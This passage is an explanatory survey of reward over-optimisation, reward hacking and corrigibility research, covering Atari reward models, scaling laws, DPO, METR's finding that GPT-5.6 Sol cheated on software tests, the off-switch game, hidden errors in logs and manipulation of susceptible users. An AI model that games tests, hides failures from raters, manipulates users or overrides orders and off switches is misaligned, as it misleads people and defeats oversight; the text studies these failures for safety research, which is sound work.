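| 0.1 | 99.9% | −1.50 | −11.49 |

The learned reward improves in every row. The true reward improves at first because the policy gives up the shortcut, but then it collapses. This is over-optimisation, and it raises the question of whether having a reward to maximise is itself the weakness.

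### Exploiting a reward or interfering with it

The policy in the table exploits an error in the reward. A machine could also raise its score by interfering with the process that computes the reward, for example by resetting the clock that times the walk. In the coding task with four tests for a median function, a program that stores the four expected answers exploits a gap in the tests, while one that rewrites the test file interferes with the tests themselves.

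These problems need different solutions. More tests would catch the stored answers, but adding tests doesn't help if the policy can rewrite the tests. Developers have to keep even perfect tests out of the policy's reach. Most measurements so far concern exploitation, because the policies in those experiments had no access to the scoring process.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert on nine games, then trained with a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons. The reward model kept learning from new clips while the agent trained.

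The researchers tested the finished reward models by freezing the one from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score plummeted.

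The original agents could find loopholes too, but once an exploit became common, the annotator saw clips of it and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although true scores sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training. The frozen models had been corrected while training the original agent, and the new agent probably found exploits that the original had never tried.

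Collecting more feedback does not help if the feedback is flawed. When human contractors compared clips, they favoured those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

### Two laws of over-optimisation

Atari games have a true score, but the nearest equivalent for a chatbot's answers is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold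 score.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R followed these laws:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods (this β is not the penalty strength). Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which errors in the proxy reduce it.

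For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the law for reinforcement learning gives a gain of 1.45 at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4). The gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 4.5 (a divergence of about 20), then falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and to zero at d ≈ 12. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Few papers in this literature test a prediction this way. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish that more capable policies never over-optimise faster.

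One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. When given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Results for single questions are erratic, however. When given 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

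Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average is then expected to be 2 better than average, and one that scores 6 above is expected to be 3 better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but optimising harder still raises the expected true quality. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind account for most of β.

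In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. treat a policy that actively manipulates its proxy reward model as a separate case. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. The design also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

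Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak penalty, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected.

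DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the data. Suppose the reference policy takes the pavement, the shortcut and the flowerbed equally often, β = 1, and the pavement wins 90% of its comparisons with the shortcut. The loss is lowest when the policy takes the pavement nine times as often as the shortcut. Both of these policies do that:

| | Pavement | Shortcut | Flowerbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
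| Policy B | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

Their losses are identical because no comparison included the flowerbed. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

A separate reward model has the same gap in its evidence. But RLHF samples from the policy throughout training, so trips through the flowerbed would appear in the samples and somebody could label them. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so its developers get no warning. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even without a separate reward model, whenever training moves a policy beyond what the evidence covers.

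### What more comparisons can buy

The obvious response is to collect more evidence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They also analysed a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy's average gain can exceed

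$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how many answers it has any information about. The square root and logarithm appear because the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. The divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of M, so it rises by only about 4.6 with a hundred times as much data.

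In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy could reach followed the predicted curve closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000 (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). A plain logarithm fitted about as well when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they still need to test the law on trained policies and human judgements. If the law holds there too, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a very expensive way to make hard optimisation safe. But the theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover comparisons chosen to target a policy's latest exploit.

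### Exploiting tests and scorers

Verifiable rewards avoid the error that Gao and colleagues measured, because no reward model has to score unfamiliar answers. Models can still exploit these rewards if there is a way to pass the tests without doing the task, and recent models are good at finding one.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests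 or the expected answer.

The estimate depends enormously on how METR counts these runs, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A scorer that checked only the final result would give the figure in the last row, which overstates the model's horizon more than twentyfold compared with METR's usual rule.

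These runs were an evaluation, not training, and they don't show how the model came to cheat. METR also says that its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Still, a model that cheated this way in training, and got past the developers' checks, would earn full marks and become more likely to cheat again. METR's examples fall between exploitation and interference. The scorer computes what its designers intended, but the model has information that they assumed it would lack.

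### How exposed each method is

| Method | What hard optimisation can exploit | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Quirks of a finite set of demonstrations | The best possible score comes from matching the demonstrator |
| IRL | The current reward's errors, including a preference for the expert's style | Refitting the reward against the learner's latest behaviour |
| CIRL | Anything missing from the prior | Continued contact with the person, if the prior allows for what they mean |
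| RLHF | The reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers | New labels, and a penalty for leaving the reference policy |
| DPO | Answers that the comparisons don't cover | The same penalty in principle, though often weak in practice |
| Verifiable rewards | Gaps in the check, and access to it | Better checks, and isolation of the scorer |

Cloning is the safest method on this measure. Training harder produces a closer copy of the demonstrations, or at worst one that fits quirks of the recording, and it should not lead the agent to the flowerbed if no demonstrator went there. But cloning tends to perform worse. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents that also learned from preferences beat pure imitation in eight of the nine games. The exception was Private Eye, where preference feedback made performance much worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of better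 play.

A learner can exploit the reward in IRL, but in adversarial versions the reward keeps changing. If the learner finds a trick that the expert never used, the next update treats it as a bad example and lowers its reward. This works only while the reward is still being refitted, on earlier tricks as well as new ones. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of past answers, their policy cycled through the same few tricks. A reward taken from IRL and then frozen for use elsewhere lacks this protection, like the frozen models in Atari.

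A CIRL assistant whose prior omits the flowerbed can't learn that it matters to the walker. It has to explain the walker's detours around the flowerbed using only its weights for time and grass, so it may wrongly conclude that the walker doesn't mind extra minutes. More detours make it more confident in this conclusion and give it less reason to ask.

The strongest case against having a reward therefore comes from comparing it with cloning rather than with DPO. Optimising a reward can find behaviour that no person demonstrated, including both the footbridge and the flowerbed.

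### Remedies

**Fresh feedback** has the best evidence behind it. Besides the Atari results, Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of training in k stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the stages' distances add up, the gold score rises by an extra

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

With the illustrative constants above, splitting the journey to d ≈ 4.5 into four stages would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 4.3. This is probably too optimistic, because the law is unreliable at short distances, where it implies infinitely fast improvement. The remedy also needs people to keep labelling and to recognise an exploit when they see one. (The next section deals with policies that mislead their raters.)

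**Penalties for moving away from the reference policy** have weaker support. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, although they suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

Such a penalty is good at excluding gibberish, which the reference model almost never writes, but much less good at excluding a form of cheating that the model already uses occasionally. If the reference policy does something with probability q, a policy that always does it needs a KL divergence of only −ln q. That is 6.9 for the flowerbed, at one morning in a thousand, and 13.8 for something the reference policy does once in a million attempts. Both are well below the divergence of 20 at which the illustrative policy did best.

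**Ensembles** of reward models can show where the reward is uncertain. If several models trained on the same task disagree about an answer, the policy should get less credit for it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much less, by supposing that an adversary can make the reward worse but pays for departing from what the models believe. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious reward is

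$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Under heavy regularisation (large β), this approaches the plain average. When β is close to zero, the exact version of the rule, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, approaches the lowest score that any model gives.

Suppose ten reward models score the flowerbed. Eight give it −1.5, and two, whose data included a complaint from the neighbour, give it −11.5. The average is −3.5, already below the bridge's −2.5. With β = 1, the exact rule gives about −9.9 and the formula gives −11.5. With β = 0.5, the formula gives −19.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that the normal approximation can be far too cautious when the models' scores fall into two separate groups.

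If none of the ten had seen the complaint, all of them would give −1.5, the variance would be zero, and the rule would offer no protection. Shared errors like this are the main weakness of ensembles. Hahami and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but that their members can share errors, which is likely when they learn from the same comparisons. Hahami and colleagues' own paper is purely theoretical, so it gives a reason for the formula but no evidence that it works better in training.

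None of these remedies helps much when a test suite has a gap. Several copies of the same tests will all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the gap. Developers can add tests, isolate the scorer and monitor for cheating, but it is hard to tell from monitoring whether the cheating has stopped. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so visible, and warned that much better behaviour in future models could mean that they had learned to evade detection.

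### Measuring whether a remedy scales

A higher score after a fixed amount of training is weak evidence for a remedy, because the remedy may only have delayed the peak slightly. A better experiment would train policies of several sizes, with and without the remedy, and continue well past the expected peak. The researchers would evaluate the policies with a source of judgement that plays no part in training or in choosing when to stop. For code, this could be a much larger test suite that the policy can't access, and for written answers, it could be experts with plenty of time. The researchers would also give each method the same budget for human labour, since otherwise methods that collect fresh feedback would have an unfair advantage.

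The researchers would mainly measure how the peak true score, and the amount of optimisation needed to reach it, change with policy size. Following Gao and colleagues' example, they should fit these trends on the smaller policies and publish a prediction for the largest before training it. If the peak comes earlier as policies get more capable, the remedy doesn't scale, even if it helps at every size tested.

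They would also have to measure how much cheating their monitor misses. They could plant loopholes of varying subtlety in the training tasks, keep a hidden log of each use, and compare the log with the monitor's reports. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of uses by a small model and 60% by a large one. If reported cheating falls from 10% of the small model's runs to 7% of the large model's, the true rate has risen from about 10.5% to 11.7%.

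## Does the learner have reason to ask, defer and report honestly?

The main argument for CIRL over RLHF is that it gives the machine its own reasons to ask about unclear instructions, let people stop it and report its failures. Developers would then have less cheating to catch. A CIRL assistant maximises a reward that only the person knows, so anything the person does is useful evidence of that reward. An RLHF policy learns to raise a reward model's score, which doesn't change when a user objects after training.

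### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this argument on a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose U, the utility of the robot's action, is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person knows which. Acting at once yields 2p − 1 on average, while waiting yields p, because a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The gain from waiting is therefore 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the robot is 50% sure the action is good, 0.1 when it is 90% sure, and never negative.

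Now suppose the person makes the right decision with probability q. Waiting is worth pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q − 1, and the gain over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = q - \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

| Person decides correctly | Robot 50% sure | Robot 90% sure | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 73% | 0.23 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.40 | −0.49 |

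The robot should wait only if the person is more reliable than its own best guess. The third row is a Boltzmann-rational person with T = 1, the literature's default model of a human, who would lose control of any robot that was more than 73% sure of its guess. A robot with no doubt defers only to somebody who never errs. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

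They also derive the gain for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

Here π^H is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and an override is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on U. The second is the loss overrides would cause if they happened at random, regardless of U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule as unrealistic, and shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

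A robot that takes its reward as given has only the second term. It learns nothing about U from a press of the switch, so it can never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and stopping. This is the theoretical case against a fixed reward model. In practice, an RLHF-trained chatbot may still stop when a user tells it to, because raters favoured answers that complied. But that habit comes from the training data and may not extend to situations unlike those the raters saw.

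The theorem describes an agent that calculates expected value from an explicit belief, so it may not apply to a neural network trained with CIRL either. Training a network in an assistance game doesn't guarantee that it works this way. The network might instead learn habits that earn reward on the training tasks, and defer only on those tasks.

### Deference wears off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, do so, and then decide for itself. Even a robot that leaves the switch alone becomes harder to stop as it learns. If the person is right 95% of the time, the robot defers when it is 90% sure but not when it is 96% sure.

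Designers can't simply make the robot less sure, because in simulations it was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Keeping it artificially unsure reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same trade-off over many rounds. In each round, a person gives the robot an order, and the robot infers the person's reward from the orders so far and decides whether to obey. The paper proves that the best such robot is fully obedient only if the person never errs. Otherwise it does better than an obedient robot by ignoring mistaken orders, and its eventual advantage is larger when the person is less reliable. In the simulations, the robot's obedience declined until it followed only correct orders.

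This helps if the robot's model is right. But suppose a delivery robot knows about time and grass but not about the neighbour's flowerbed, and the walker sends it along the pavement. The flowerbed route is faster and has no grass, so no positive weights on time and grass would make the pavement the best choice. The robot treats the order as a mistake and drives through the flowers, however often the walker repeats it. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features were generally less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient, because they had more ways to make sense of an order.

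They suggest two safeguards. One is for the robot to act on the reward that best fits the orders, rather than on an average over all plausible rewards. Such a robot follows the first order it receives whenever any reward in its model could justify that order, and its choices don't change if its designers misjudge how noisy the person is. The other is a trial period, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model would have led it to obey each one had it come first. If the model would not nearly always have done so, something is probably missing from it, and the robot stays obedient. In simulation, the trial period reduced the harm from missing features, and robots with the right features eventually did as well as they would have without it.

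### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that all of this still relies on the part of the machine most likely to be wrong. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

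The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of games this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and even with perfect instructions the person can expect no better than about −1 overall. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot uses the same faulty reward to decide whether to obey it.

Hard-coding the response to the switch raises the expected value to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is no better. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down when it should be working. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, any small benefit from avoiding the switch will make the robot avoid it.

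Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as the sign error, and that a trial period can miss some faults. Suppose the robot's map shows the pavement and the flowerbed path as one route. Because the robot can't tell the two apart, it predicts every order in the trial correctly, and from then on it drives through the flowers.

These examples undermine the idea that uncertainty about the reward can replace a working off switch. They don't favour RLHF either, since a fixed reward model with a sign error gives the machine no more reason to stop. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it, and thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL. It seems right to let the learned reward decide ordinary cases and have the module handle the rest.

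Other work tries to make the model less likely to be wrong, or less important:

- Flowers still standing on the fastest route suggest that people avoid them, just as a spotless carpet does. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that such evidence is especially informative about what a robot shouldn't change, though the robot would still have to recognise flowers.
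- People may be unsure of their own preferences. The simulated people in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) were still finding out which options paid best. Assistants that allowed for this helped all four kinds of imperfect learner, but assuming that the person already knew could be worse than giving no help.
- *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slightly wrong rewards can make an assistant harmful, and trains it to increase people's empowerment instead, as Ellis and colleagues later did with language models.

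A robot may fail to learn a person's goal even if the person acts flawlessly and the robot has a correct list of possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every ideal action for the real goal would also suit some other goal, a robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour can't become certain of the real goal from the person's next action.

### Questions at the right moment

The off switch is an extreme form of feedback. Most of the time, a useful assistant needs an answer to a question, and when it asks matters. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Rohin Shah and co-authors contrast assistance with methods that learn a reward in one phase and act on it in another. An assistant uses a single policy for both learning and acting, so it can wait to see which questions matter, and can make plans that depend on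 answers it doesn't have yet.

A visitor will make the walker's trip once, and the app assigns equal probability to the visitor minding grass and not minding it. When the lawn and the footbridge are both open, asking is worth 15 seconds, as calculated earlier, and answering takes 10. But the lawn is closed for mowing on 80% of mornings, and the app can find out only at the fork. If it has to ask before setting off, the question is worth only 3 seconds on average and answering still takes 10, so the app does better not to ask and to send every such visitor over the bridge. If it can ask at the fork, it asks on the 20% of mornings when the lawn is open, for a net gain of 5 seconds each time.

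Expecting an answer also affects the app's plan. If the lawn is open and the visitor can reply only at the fork, the app should go past the fork instead of straight to the bridge, as long as the detour adds no more than 5 seconds. An app that had to settle the reward before leaving would have no reason to take the detour.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to people's biases as well as their goals, so the assistant reduces its uncertainty only where this affects its decisions. Learning from human comparisons doesn't require the two-phase method, since Christiano and colleagues' raters labelled new clips throughout training. But a chatbot that has finished training normally treats its reward as settled, even if it can still ask what a particular user wants.

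### Rewarding what looks good

Honest reporting is a separate matter. An RLHF rater rewards what they believe happened, and this differs from what did happen if they see only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what follows when the rater sees an observation o, forms a belief B about the full trajectory τ, and compares outcomes by their expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns

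$$R_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\,R(\tau)$$

Suppose an agent has to install a program and the rater sees only the log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −6, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. If the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

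| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and logs any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, and would stop only if the rater suspected a hidden failure behind more than 83% of blank logs. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the rater overestimates the policy more than they would overestimate the truly best policy, so the policy looks better than the best one. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

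The other failure they describe, *overjustification*, happens when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose a different installation always works but leaves the log blank. It is worth 6, or 4 if the agent adds a long report that the rater has to read. A rater who thinks a blank log has a 50% chance of meaning success values the silent installation at 3, which is less than 4, so the agent learns to write the report. The rater is better informed but gets 4 instead of 6. Trusting blank logs wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that does nothing also leaves a blank log and would get the same credit as one that silently succeeds.

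Lang and colleagues prove that if no truly optimal policy looks best to the rater, the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal one. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that each state always produces the same observation. It also applies to DPO, because DPO fits the same judgements.

Telling the learner what the rater could see helps in some cases. In small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four cases, while a version given the rater's beliefs chose correctly in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth, which involved hidden errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the learner can't determine how much the person minds the hiding from comparisons of logs, however many it gets.

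### Training on users' approval

Paid raters have instructions and time, which ordinary users may lack. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

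A calculation shows why a model would learn to manipulate so few users. Suppose all users approve of 70% of honest answers, but the 2% who are susceptible approve of 95% of manipulative answers and the rest approve of only 40%. Manipulating everyone lowers overall approval from 70% to 41%, while manipulating only the susceptible users raises it to 70.5%. Training favours this half-point gain, and a developer who watches the average or reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

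Williams and Carroll found that adding safety training or filtering the training data with a language-model judge helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Their users were simulated, and some were designed to be manipulable, so the experiments show what training can do with such users but not how common such users are.

### Would an assistance game keep the assistant honest?

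Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The reasoning is plausible, because the assistant's return depends on what happens to the person, not on the person's opinion of it. The assistant would gain nothing by hiding the installation error in the example above. But Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out of their Minecraft comparison, so it doesn't test the claim.

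*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that it is too strong. The paper extends the game so that person and assistant may each see only part of the situation, and asks when the best assistant would restrict what the person sees. It can have a reason to do so in each of these situations:

**An assistant can have an incentive to hide information in order to learn a preference.** Suppose a new bridge takes only 1.9 minutes, so it is the best route whether or not the walker minds grass. If the walker knows it is open, they take it, and the app learns nothing about their preference. If the app hides the opening notice for a day, a walker who minds grass takes the pavement and one who doesn't takes the shortcut. This adds 0.6 minutes to the walk on average. If the bridge will then close and the app has to choose the route, knowing the preference saves 0.5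 minutes a morning, so by the second morning the time saved exceeds the time lost. The incentive disappears if the walker can tell the app their preference or is willing to help teach it.

**The person makes Boltzmann errors.** Suppose the bridge beats the pavement by 1.3 on ordinary mornings and by 10 on icy ones, and half of mornings are icy. With T = 1, a walker who sees the forecast wrongly takes the pavement on 21% of ordinary mornings and loses an average of 0.14 over all mornings. A walker who can't see it goes by the average advantage of 5.65, hardly ever takes the pavement, and loses only 0.02. The app therefore does better by hiding the forecast. The bridge is the best route whatever the forecast, but a walker who knows the morning is ordinary makes more mistakes because less is at stake.

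When the assistant knows something the person doesn't, and the two have no better way to communicate, the assistant can use interference as a signal, even if the person plays perfectly.

In these cases, the assistant hides things for the person's benefit, which is better than hiding its own failures. But whether the person benefits depends on the human model. In the icy-pavement result, a quirk of the Boltzmann rule gives the assistant a reason to hide information. Many people would also object to an app that hides forecasts, even if it got them to work faster. A designer could include that objection in the reward, but could easily forget to.

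An assistance game therefore removes the incentive that Lang and colleagues describe. But to train a language model in one, developers need the true outcome, and for real tasks they often have only somebody's judgement of it. If the judge also sees only the log, the incentive comes back.

### Do trained models ask?

A rater who compares single replies can see that a clarifying question delays help, but not how much the answer would improve the next reply. If a visitor asks for directions to work, "Take the bridge" helps immediately, while "Do you mind grass?" doesn't help until the visitor answers. We might therefore expect RLHF to produce models that guess instead of asking, and training on whole conversations to correct this.

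The 2026 studies of language-model assistants only partly fit this account. Reasoning models tend to ask less the longer they reason, which looks like the expected fault. But both REVOIR and the assistant trained to ask about pictures outperformed their comparison models while asking fewer questions, so the number of questions is a poor measure of whether a model asks well. Neither study compared a model trained on single replies with an otherwise identical one trained on whole conversations, so it is unclear how much of the problem is due to RLHF.

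Training on whole conversations does not require an assistance game. Developers could ask raters to compare complete conversations and fit an ordinary reward model to their judgements. This would reward the policy for asking useful questions, but it would still reward a final report for looking good.

### The missing comparison

A fair test would train one copy of a language model on comparisons of single replies, a second on comparisons of complete tasks, and a third in an assistance game whose human model is fitted to the same people's behaviour. Each method would get the same amount of human labour. The tasks would be ones like installing software, where the person sees a summary of the work. The researchers would keep a full record that none of the methods could use in training.

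The researchers would measure how much each question improved the result, whether the assistant stopped when told to, and how often its report matched the record. They would give some stop orders late in the task, when the assistant had strong evidence for its plan, because the off-switch argument predicts weaker deference then. If the second and third copies asked equally good questions, the benefit would come from judging complete tasks, and uncertainty about the reward would add little. If the third copy also reported more honestly, that would be the first direct support for Laidlaw and colleagues' claim.

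They would then repeat the test with people whose goals include something missing from the assistant's prior, such as a file it must not touch. Based on Milli and colleagues' results, the third copy would be expected to ignore more correct orders than before. If it still deferred at least as often as the RLHF copies, the case for CIRL would be much stronger than it is with the off-switch game alone.
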